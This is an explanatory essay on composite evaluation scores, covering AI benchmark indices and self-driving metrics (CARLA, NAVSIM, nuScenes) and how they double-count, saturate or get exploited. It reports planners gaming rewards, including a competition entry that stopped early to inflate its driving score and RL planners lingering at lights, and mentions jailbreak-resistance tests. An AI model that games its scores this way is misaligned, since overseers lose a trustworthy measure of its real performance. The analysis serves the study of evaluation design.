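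Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH (mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning) correlate at 0.50 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the difference to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. So a buyer choosing between models of similar size can't assume from the overall correlation that the one with the higher MATH score will also score higher on MuSR.

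Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that one scale can't rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, and replaces it with four.

#### Labels are a poor guide to overlap

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each is labeled as measuring and compared how they rank 53 models. Rankings from capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as rankings from those with the same label. If the labels were accurate, two reasoning benchmarks would agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark.

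Benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring method sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. This is a reason to take the overlap between the two command-line benchmarks in the Intelligence Index seriously, although Desai and colleagues tested only single-turn tasks, so their results don't show how large it is. Weighting categories equally avoids double-counting only if the category labels separate skills, and these results suggest that they often don't.

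### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Overlap is more harmful when an index is supposed to balance capability against safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks track general capability. According to Desai and colleagues' summary, the rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. If an index gives half its weight to capability and half to such a safety benchmark, a developer can raise both halves by training a more capable model, without doing any work on safety.

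Desai and colleagues found that accuracy scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, rank models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model. Readers may take it as evidence of low bias, but it may mostly measure reasoning.

But not all safety benchmarks simply measure capability. The 39 safety benchmarks in the same study often agreed only weakly with others that had the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal". Averaging them wouldn't count one property many times, but it would be hard to say what the average measured. The weak agreement might mean that some of the benchmarks are bad, or that each label covers several distinct things.

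*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looks at safety tests for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign and was close to zero on average (−0.14 for a measure of misalignment and 0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). After adjusting for capability, the developer still accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in safety ranks on the misalignment measure and 57% on the jailbreak measure. The set of models was limited and some of the paper's intervals are wide, but the results are hard to explain if safety scores reflect only capability. An index designer therefore has to check each safety benchmark separately for overlap with capability.

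### One general ability or many separate ones

A strong first component could mean that benchmarks repeat each other, or that models have a general ability that all the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's Claudiness post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

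How much harm double-counting does depends on why benchmark scores correlate. If the benchmarks all measure one underlying ability, BBH and MMLU-Pro are repeated measurements of it, and counting both reduces noise and does little harm. If the correlation depends on developers' priorities, it could break down when those change, and double-counting would then steer developers towards the repeated skill.

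The Claudiness post finds modest evidence for the contingent world in the second component of Epoch's data. Models that score high on this component tend to be strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which the post attributes to Anthropic's priorities. However, the component was only borderline significant, and the post says the evidence isn't very strong.

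Krakauer found that the first component across four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of specialised reasoning models, but acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. With only four models, a single unusual one can change the result. Saturation may also explain part of the fall, because a benchmark on which every model scores about the same can't correlate strongly with the others.

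Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found one, probably because the studies sampled different tests and models.

The truth is presumably somewhere between the two worlds. Either way, a high correlation isn't enough to show that an index double-counts. The test is still whether the benchmarks measure the same thing by definition, or whether anyone could raise one without raising the other. By that test, the Berkeley leaderboard's three categories for simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript look redundant. BBH and MMLU-Pro are less clearly redundant, because a developer might be able to raise a model's MMLU-Pro score by teaching it more facts, without making it better at the reasoning puzzles in BBH.

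### What saturation did to the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis has repeatedly had to replace benchmarks in its index. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because models had saturated it. Version 4.3, released the same month, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a banking benchmark with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a wider range of work and has private questions. Artificial Analysis said the changes in the two versions were meant to bring the index closer to real work, use more private tests to prevent gaming, and reduce saturation.

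The revisions widened GPT-6 Astra's apparent lead over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 4 points on version 4.2 to 6 points on version 4.3, where the two scored 53 and 47. Neither model had changed, and the new benchmarks made up only 15% of the weight. Because the published scores are rounded, the true increase could be smaller than 2 points.

A benchmark on which models score well below the maximum can affect a composite index more than its weight suggests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%, so with a weight of 10% the benchmark contributed 1.9 points to Astra's lead. GDP.pdf had the same weight but contributed only 0.5 points, based on the scores published with version 4.2 (33.2% and 28.2%).

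Absolute scores moved much further. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 63 points on version 4.1.1. The same model scored 51 on version 4.3. A chart that combined the two scores would show a steep decline caused entirely by harder tests.

Version 5.0 came out in October, with 65% of its weight on benchmarks that were new to the index or, like CritPt and AA-Omniscience, in a new version. Replacing saturated tests keeps the ranking useful, but at this pace the scores of a developer's models from last year and this year soon can't be compared unless Artificial Analysis retests the older model. The ECI handles this better because it puts old and new benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, uses the method to track capabilities over time. But Epoch refits the whole scale when new results come in, so a model's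 ECI can shift slightly without any new tests of that model.

### Ceilings caused by faulty tests

A benchmark can stop rewarding real improvement well below 100% if some of its tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems and runs tests to check each fix. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI looked at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If correct solutions always failed on those problems, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. (The audit targeted problems that models often failed, so the rate of 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362.)

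Such a hidden ceiling is worse than an ordinary cap because a model that reaches it can still raise its score without getting better at fixing software, for example by reproducing the original programmers' solution from memory to pass the faulty tests.

Faulty tests also distort the ECI, because Epoch assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%. Suppose a benchmark had a real ceiling of 83.6% and a slope of 0.21. A perfect programmer would score 83.6%, which the formula would convert to a capability only 7.8 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the programmer was. The four-score rule wouldn't catch this, since 83.6% lies between 10% and 90%. In practice, a model's other scores would pull its estimate up, and the fit might also give the benchmark a gentler slope.

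Artificial Analysis has found similar problems in its own tests. Its grader for SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, used to stop programs after 60 seconds and mark them as failed. Some were correct but slow, so a developer could have raised the score by making programs faster without making them more accurate. Version 4.2 raised the limit to 300 seconds and corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer keys of a benchmark on reading long documents.

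A plateau in the best scores may be a sign of a hidden ceiling. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best score over time and estimated that progress would level off at 92% on GPQA Diamond and 94% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Each estimate rests on at most eight data points, and the same method gave an impossible 104% for the coding benchmark HumanEval. The curves therefore can't establish that the remaining questions are faulty, but they suggest which benchmarks are worth checking.

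### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Choosing benchmarks that rank models differently could reduce overlap, but Zhang and Hardt (2024) argue that an index faces a trade-off between diverse tasks and a stable ranking.

Suppose model A scores 80 on one test and 60 on another, while model B scores 65 and 77. With equal weights, B leads 71 to 70. If the first test gets 60% of the weight, A leads 72 to 69.8. If one model had scored higher on both tests, it would have led with any positive weights.

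There is also a limit on how well any single number can represent two tests that disagree. If the tests correlate at $\rho$, a composite can't correlate with both of them at more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

For BBH and MMLU-Pro, with $\rho = 0.96$, the limit is 0.99, so one number represents both tests almost perfectly. For two uncorrelated tests, the limit is 0.71. For MATH and MuSR in the group of 188 models, with $\rho = -0.64$, it is 0.42, the figure Sha and Zhao report for any composite with positive weights. A buyer would learn rather little about at least one of the two skills from a model's rank on such a composite.

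Redundant benchmarks don't guarantee a stable ranking. When Sha and Zhao assigned random weights to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model changed 38% of the time, even though the benchmarks amount to fewer than two effective dimensions. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics. Overlapping benchmarks can rank thousands of models in broadly the same order while the weights still determine which comes first, since the leading models are often close. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Fable did better on business projects and scientific programming, and Astra did better on command-line work and automation, so slightly different weights would separate them.

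### Has anyone exploited these flaws?

There is fairly strong evidence that these flaws distort indices. Near-duplicate benchmarks appear on the same leaderboard, accuracy on BBQ correlates with reasoning, and faulty tests have marked correct programs as wrong. These distortions can occur without any misconduct by developers. For example, Astra's lead over Sol grew because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because OpenAI changed the model.

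There is much less evidence of exploitation. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of benchmarks with private questions or answers in version 4.2, then raised it from 40% to 45% in version 4.3. It describes this as a way to prevent gaming, but doesn't accuse any developer of it. Epoch says there is "some evidence" that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI overstates those models' capabilities and understates how far they trail proprietary models.

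Even that would exploit individual benchmarks rather than the way an index combines them. To show that a developer exploited double-counting, one would need evidence that it concentrated on a skill because several components reward it, and that the index rose while performance on other skills stayed flat or fell. For saturation, one would need evidence that a developer let a skill slip because the index no longer rewarded it. Neither Epoch nor Artificial Analysis reports a case of either kind. Developers do have an incentive to exploit the index, but training a generally better model will also raise their score, so one can't tell from the scores alone which they did.

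## Composite scores for self-driving systems and how planners exploit them

The planner in a self-driving system decides where the car goes next. Researchers rank planners by composites of progress, safety and often comfort. In 2024, a team worked out that its planner would score higher if the car stopped early on every route, and it exploited the composite's formula by entering a competition with a planner that did so.

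### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is a simulator in which planners drive through virtual towns. Its public ranking, the CARLA Leaderboard, calculates a driving score for each route. In version 2.0 the formula was

$$\mathrm{DS} = R \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

$R$ is the percentage of the route that the planner completes, $n_j$ is its number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the factor for that type. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

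Suppose a route is 10 km long and a planner hits one vehicle per kilometre. The planner scores $20 \times 0.6^2 = 7.2$ if it stops after 2 km and $100 \times 0.6^{10} = 0.6$ if it finishes the route. The assumed collision rate is lower than the 1.65 per kilometre that *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos et al., 2026) reports for a leading planner in a town it hadn't seen in training.

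Driving the second kilometre doubles the completed distance and multiplies the penalty by 0.6, so the score changes by a factor of $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ and rises. For the third kilometre the factor is $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, and the score falls. More generally, if infractions multiply the score by $I$ per kilometre on a route of length $L$, the score after $d$ kilometres is

$$\mathrm{DS}(d) = 100\,\frac{d}{L}\,I^{\,d}$$

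which is highest at $d = -1/\ln I$. For $I = 0.6$ that is 1.96 km. The best stopping point doesn't depend on $L$, so it would be the same on a 100 km route. A planner with a steady collision rate should stop once it has driven far enough to expect about two vehicle collisions.

This failure occurs because the formula multiplies the score by a penalty factor for each infraction, so the combined factor shrinks exponentially while route completion grows only linearly. The planner has not reached a cap, since every kilometre and every collision still changes the score. The two dimensions are not redundant either, since completing a route is a different property from avoiding collisions.

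### Stopping early in a competition

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) derived and used this result in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. Their planner, TransFuser++, learns by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert with access to information a real car wouldn't have. They estimated $I = 0.43$ for TransFuser++, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Because this was only an estimate, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

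The entry came second in the 2024 CARLA Challenge among planners that drive from sensor data. It completed 11.8% of the route distance and scored 5.6, while the top entry completed 18.1% and scored 6.9. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that every good entry stopped early, whether explicitly or implicitly. Low completion alone doesn't show that any team stopped its car early on purpose, because a car can also get stuck after a crash.

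They also tested early stopping on 20 long validation routes in a single town, Town13. They propose a normalised driving score, which replaces the number of infractions with the number per kilometre:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{DS}} = R \times I$$

In the table, the runs with early stopping end after 1 km. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adopts the normalised score for long routes and lists the score's values for the runs without early stopping. Each of the two approximate values is the product of average completion and average $I$.

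| Planner | Stops early | Route completed | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | no | 68.5% | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | yes | 11.5% | 5.10 | about 2.1 |
| TransFuser++, trained without Town13 | no | 50.2% | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| TransFuser++, trained without Town13 | yes | 10.9% | 3.73 | about 1.3 |
| PDM-Lite | no | 92.4% | 40.20 | 61.55 |

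Stopping after 1 km multiplied the driving score of the first version by more than five, although the planner itself was unchanged. On the normalised score, stopping early lowers the result for both versions. (For these figures, Zimmerlin and colleagues multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2, so that the normalised scores would be in a similar range to the original ones.)

The original formula also obscured a real difference between planners that didn't stop. The version trained on all towns completed considerably more of the routes but scored slightly lower than the version trained without Town13. The 0.12-point gap could be noise, since Zimmerlin and colleagues found that identical planners' scores differed by more than a point across repeated submissions. On the normalised score, the version trained on all towns scored more than twice as high as the other.

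### The new penalty in Leaderboard 2.1

The CARLA Leaderboard has since changed its penalty to encourage planners to finish. As Koran and colleagues describe it, version 2.1 multiplies route completion by

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a static object. The table applies all three formulas to the planner with one vehicle collision per kilometre, using the original factor of 0.6 for the normalised score.

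| Stops after | Leaderboard 2.0 | Normalised | Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 30.0 | 11.1 |
| 10 km (finishes) | 0.6 | 60.0 | 12.5 |

Under both new formulas, a planner with a steady collision rate scores highest by finishing the route. But infractions aren't always spread evenly. Suppose a planner has driven 5 km without a collision and expects two in the harder second half. Under version 2.1, it scores 50 if it stops and $100/(1 + 1.4) = 41.7$ if it goes on. The normalised score favours finishing in this case, giving about 90 for finishing and 50 for stopping. It would still reward stopping just before a very dangerous stretch, though. A planner that has driven 2 km safely and then has three collisions in the third kilometre drops from 20 to 18.

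Version 2.1 also takes a smaller share of the remaining score for each additional vehicle collision, whereas version 2.0 took 40% every time. On a completed route, the first collision lowers the version 2.1 score from 100 to 58.8, but the tenth lowers it only from 13.7 to 12.5. A developer whose planner crashes often therefore gains little from preventing one crash.

Koran and colleagues' results suggest that driving farther still lowers a planner's score to some extent. They added a collision-warning signal to TransFuser++ and either fine-tuned the existing model or trained a new one from scratch. The model trained from scratch completed more of the routes (46.4% against 41.9%) and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre (1.58 against 1.61), but its driving score was lower (4.88 against 5.07). Koran and colleagues attribute this to infractions other than collisions. However, the model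 also drove farther, so it had more collisions in total (about 177 against 168), and the formula counts total infractions rather than infractions per kilometre.

### An additive reward and the green lights

Adding the terms instead of multiplying them causes different problems. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained planners in CARLA by reinforcement learning with two rewards. One, taken from an earlier planner called Roach, adds up separate terms at every time step, including how close the car's speed, position and orientation are to ideal values defined by a set of rules.

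With this reward, some planners learned to wait at green lights. The ideal speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there earns the full speed reward at each time step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a planner can wait through the green phase and soon earn the full reward again. In many training runs the planner eventually stopped doing this, but the finished planners still slowed down as they approached green lights.

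Jaeger and colleagues base their alternative on route completion alone. At each time step, the planner earns the percentage of the route it has just covered, multiplied by a factor below 1 if it is, for example, speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one point. The planner can earn at most 100 points on a route, so it can't keep accumulating points by waiting. After a collision, it keeps nearly everything it has earned, whereas under CARLA's driving score a collision in the ninth kilometre reduces the credit for the first eight.

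The table compares the two rewards at two batch sizes, giving the average driving score and its standard deviation over five training runs. The batch size is the number of simulator steps used in each update of the model.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The additive reward did best at the smaller batch size, probably because its frequent feedback makes learning easier. At the larger size it almost completely failed because the planners got stuck standing still on many routes, and the traffic lights were not the cause. Suppose speed, position and orientation are each worth up to one point per time step. A car parked in the middle of its lane and facing the right way still gets two of the three points, while a planner that is just learning to move may lose both of those before it learns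 to steer.

The comparison doesn't prove that adding is worse than multiplying, because the rewards also differ in their components, and Jaeger and colleagues have only a hypothesis for why larger batches make planners more likely to get stuck. But larger batches let developers spread training over many simulators, so a reward that works only with small batches is a serious limitation. With a batch of 16,384 and 300 million simulator steps, a slightly modified version of their planner reached a driving score of 64, compared with 31 after 10 million steps.

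### What NAVSIM's score stops counting

Caps matter more in NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real drives. The planner sees the recorded scene and produces a plan for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along the plan, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

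The first two terms act as gates, and the other three form a weighted average.

| Term | What it measures | Possible values | What earns nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the planner's fault | 0, 0.5 (static object) or 1 | Passing other road users at a greater distance |
| DAC | The car stays on the drivable area | 0 or 1 | Keeping away from the edge of the road |
| EP | Progress relative to a rule-based reference planner | 0 to 1 | Driving farther than the reference planner |
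| TTC | Time to collision if the car kept its speed and direction | 0 or 1 | Any time beyond the pass mark |
| C | Comfort: six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning | 0 or 1 | Driving more smoothly within the limits |

Only progress varies continuously, and it is capped at 1 because the formula divides the planner's progress by the larger of its own progress and the reference planner's. If neither would travel more than 5 metres, as in a traffic jam, any plan that passes the gates gets a progress score of 1.

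The comfort limits are wide. A plan passes if it brakes at less than 4.05 m/s² and accelerates at less than 2.40 m/s², so braking at 4 m/s² scores the same as braking at 1 m/s². *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 410 comfort failures in 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). Without those failures, the average score would rise by about 0.02 points out of 100. Comfort's nominal weight in the average is 17%, but its effective weight must be close to zero. One of the six checks can't fail, because the model of the car always reports a sideways acceleration of zero.

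Time to collision may not do much more to separate planners. In a later set of tests, Zhu and colleagues report the average of each term for ten planners under two ways of moving the car. In all 20 cases, the averages for time to collision and avoiding collisions are within 0.05 of each other. Averages can't show whether the same scenes fail both checks, but many probably do. In most of those scenes, the collision gate has already set the score to zero, so failing on time to collision changes nothing. Progress would then be the main difference between plans that pass the gates.

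Some of the overlap is built into the formula. Hitting a static object sets NC to 0.5, which halves the total, and NAVSIM also halves the planner's progress before calculating EP. A plan with an EP of 0.8 that passes everything else scores $(4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92$. If it hits a bollard, halving the total alone would give 0.46. Halving the progress as well gives $0.5 \times (2 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.375$, and if the plan also fails the time-to-collision check, the score is 0.17. This double-counting does little harm, because it makes developers more careful about collisions.

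#### A planner that learns from perfect scores

The emphasis on progress is visible in a planner that learns directly from the score. *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collects every plan from its model that gets the maximum score on a training scene, then trains the model to imitate those plans along with the human driver's. The table compares the trained planner with the human drivers in the recordings.

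| | VAULT | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 92.9 | 87.5 |
| Comfort | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Total (PDMS) | 94.6 | 94.8 |

The human drivers fall 5.2 points short of a perfect total. Their shortfall in progress accounts for all of it, since $12.5 \times 5/12 = 5.2$. They lose almost no points except for not getting as far in four seconds as a rule-based planner would.

VAULT loses only about 3.0 points on progress and 0.2 on comfort. Its total is 5.4 points short of perfect, so it must lose roughly another 2.3 on collisions, driving off the road and time to collision combined. The two totals are nearly equal because extra progress compensates for more safety failures. Xing and colleagues mention the trade-off with comfort, but comfort is the smaller part of the trade-off at these weights.

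### Whether the second version counts comfort twice

NAVSIM's second version adds gates for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), and extends the weighted average:

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \mathrm{DDC} \times \mathrm{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{LK} + 2\,\mathrm{HC} + 2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}$$

LK stands for lane keeping. Two comfort terms, history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC), replace the single one, so the nominal share of comfort rises from 2/12 (17%) to 4/16 (25%).

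History comfort and extended comfort measure different things, though their names make them look redundant. History comfort applies the old limits to the car's recorded motion and planned motion joined together. Extended comfort compares two consecutive plans where they overlap in time, and fails if they differ too much in acceleration, jerk or turning. A planner whose plans are each gentle but differ too much from one to the next would pass the first check and fail the second.

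Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after reinforcement learning on 5,462 synthetic scenes. For the three planners whose extended comfort got worse, its pass rate fell by 30 to 53 percentage points, while history comfort changed by less than one point. The two measures therefore aren't redundant by the test of whether one can change without the other.

But history comfort has nearly the same problem as the old comfort term. On NAVSIM's main test set, most planners pass it about 98% of the time, so half of the new comfort weight rarely separates planners. Most of the difference in their comfort scores comes from the extended comfort term, where a drop of 53 points lowers the total by up to 6.6 points before the gates are applied.

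### Imitation-trained and reward-trained planners

If planners exploit a composite, their scores should rise while their driving gets worse in ways the formula doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing published planners trained to imitate human drivers with versions that were further trained or upgraded to score higher. The table shows results for both versions on NAVSIM's main test set, with scores out of 100. Heading jitter measures how much the planned direction changes from one half-second to the next.

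| Planner | PDMS | Same plans under EPDMS | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
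| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All five planners improved on PDMS, but four got worse at keeping to their lane and produced more erratic plans. The exception, NoRD, chooses its plans from a fixed set based on human driving. This may have protected it, but it also started from a much lower score and so had more room to improve. Zhu and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right.

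#### Omitted dimensions

The first version of NAVSIM gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this with 42 pairs of plans that had matching speed profiles and passed the same safety checks. One plan in each pair followed the route, and the other travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic. The average PDMS differed by 0.002 points out of 100. When they recalculated the scores with driving direction as a gate, the wrong-way plans scored 80 points lower.

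PDMS does not count direction compliance, and this omission has an effect similar to that of a cap or a redundant dimension. Direction compliance fell in both ReCogDrive models, and also when another system, TOAD, searched for plans with the highest predicted PDMS. It rose slightly when TOAD searched with a version of the score that includes direction, but that test also used a different model and different weights.

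#### How much the comfort cap explains

The clearest evidence on the comfort cap comes from nuPlan, a related benchmark that tests planners over 15 seconds. Reinforcement learning raised the total score of a planner called Plan-R1 from 85.5 to 88.9 when other traffic followed its recorded path, and from 81.0 to 87.7 when traffic reacted to the car. It also raised the highest jerk along the direction of travel, which passengers feel as a sudden change in acceleration, by 18% and 24% respectively. The pass mark kept most of this increase out of the score, as the share of drives that passed the comfort check fell only from 99.9% to 99.7% in the first case and from 99.6% to 98.7% in the second.

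But passengers might hardly notice it. Even after training, peak jerk averaged about 1 m/s³, well below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13. On a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, both versions of DiffusionDrive and the human drivers used only about a third of the permitted range, even on the comfort check where they came closest to the limit.

Zhu and colleagues also rescored DiffusionDrive's plans with three comfort measures that keep rewarding smoother driving. The second version of the planner stayed ahead under all three, though the harshest measure cut its lead to 65% of the original on one set of scenes and 75% on another.

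The cap leaves developers with many ties. DiffusionDrive's second version generates 800 candidate plans per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several plans tied for the highest PDMS, 147 on average. Some of the tied plans were almost straight, while others swung repeatedly from side to side. EPDMS barely helped, leaving ties in 269 scenes.

The erratic plans may not be an exploit of the formula, because NAVSIM scores the simulated car's motion after the controller has smoothed it. For the smaller ReCogDrive model, peak acceleration in the plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² after reinforcement learning, but the car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's plans and removed over 70% of the jitter, PDMS changed by less than one point. Jitter therefore has little effect on the score, so optimizing for PDMS does little to discourage it.

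### When the gains reverse

A smoothing controller would be harmless if every car had the same one. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran planners in a simulator where they could replan every half second for four seconds. The usual controller followed each plan in one condition, while in the other, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly at the planned positions. Both conditions used the same scenes, traffic and scoring. The table gives PDMS before and after optimisation, which for TOAD means searching for better plans instead of training further.

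| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

Reinforcement learning considerably improved three planners' results with the controller but considerably worsened them under playback, which doesn't use the controller. Under playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 of 288 scenes before reinforcement learning and in 111 afterwards. With the controller, the number fell from 66 to 27.

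The reversal seems to require repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues fixed Qwen-Drive's first plan and let the car follow it for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only half a point. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of its plans predicted that the car would slow down between the first half-second and the next. But each new plan tended to raise the predicted speed, by 2.2 m/s on average. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

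These results are the study's strongest sign that a higher score can mean worse driving, but a flaw in the formula doesn't explain them. PDMS itself fell sharply under playback, mostly because the gates for collisions and leaving the road worked as intended. The problem was that scores from the original test condition didn't carry over to playback. A developer who changed only the weights or removed the comfort cap would probably still have missed it.

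Results on the second version of NAVSIM are a milder warning. On 450 difficult scenes, reinforcement learning had raised the PDMS of the two ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive by between 6 and 11 points. Under the full EPDMS procedure, which also tests planners on synthetic variants of each scene, their scores changed by −0.8, −0.8 and +0.3 points, none distinguishable from zero. NoRD still gained 7.9 points. The drop in extended comfort explains part of the difference. The full procedure also replaces the recorded images with computer-generated ones, so it isn't a pure test of the new formula.

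The playback study has other limits. It covers four-second scenes that the benchmark's designers selected because an earlier planner had failed on them, and the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. Zhu and colleagues tested one published model per planner, so they can't say how much results would vary between training runs. They don't claim that the planners learned to rely on the controller's smoothing, although that would be one explanation. A real car has a controller, so the failures under playback don't show that these planners would leave a real road.

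### Errors above 1 in the nuScenes detection score

A planner depends on a detector that tells it where the other road users are, and the best-known score for detectors also contains a cap. The nuScenes benchmark combines detection accuracy with five kinds of error:

$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, e_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The mean average precision, mAP, is high when a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. The errors $e_i$ are in an object's position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), speed (in metres per second), and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. An error of 0 adds 0.1 to the score, and an error of 1 or more adds nothing.

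Reducing the average speed error from 3 m/s to 1.1 m/s therefore adds nothing to the score, while a further reduction to 0.9 m/s adds 0.01. A detector that misjudges orientation by 60 degrees on average scores the same as one that is wrong by 120 degrees, because one radian is about 57 degrees. This cap hides differences between the worst detectors, whereas the help-desk cap hides differences between the fastest assistants. If a developer can't get the average speed error below 1 m/s, the score gives them no incentive to reduce it, even though a planner needs a car's speed to predict where it will be.

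The cap is needed because, without it, an average speed error of 11 m/s would subtract a full point, more than all the other components could add. Its level is harder to defend because it depends on the units. If nuScenes measured speed in kilometres per hour, the same rule would give no credit for an average error above 0.28 m/s.

The benchmark also averages each error over the types of object before applying the cap. Suppose a detector's speed error is 0.4 m/s for cars and 2.0 m/s for motorcycles. The average is 1.2, which is above the cap of 1, so the detector gets no credit for speed despite doing well on cars. Capping each type's error first would give scores of 0.6 for cars and 0 for motorcycles, for an average of 0.3. Any further improvement on cars would then raise the score, whereas under the actual formula improvements on either type earn nothing until the average error drops below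 1.

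## Orthogonality as a design principle

The usual remedy for redundant dimensions is to make them orthogonal, or independent of each other. This doesn't solve the problem of caps. The five errors in the nuScenes score measure quite different things, but increases in any of them above 1 still don't affect the score. How well orthogonality prevents double-counting also depends on which kind of independence the designer means.

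### Three meanings

Two dimensions are orthogonal in meaning if their definitions don't overlap, in the data if their scores are uncorrelated across the systems measured, and in what a developer controls if the developer can change either one without changing the other. The help-desk company could find pairs of dimensions that are orthogonal in one of these senses but not in another.

| Pair | Distinct definitions | Uncorrelated scores | Separately changeable |
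|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness and detail, both marked by length | only on paper | no | no |
| Accuracy on billing and on technical questions | yes | no | yes |
| Length and speed, if wordier assistants run on faster hardware | yes | yes | no |

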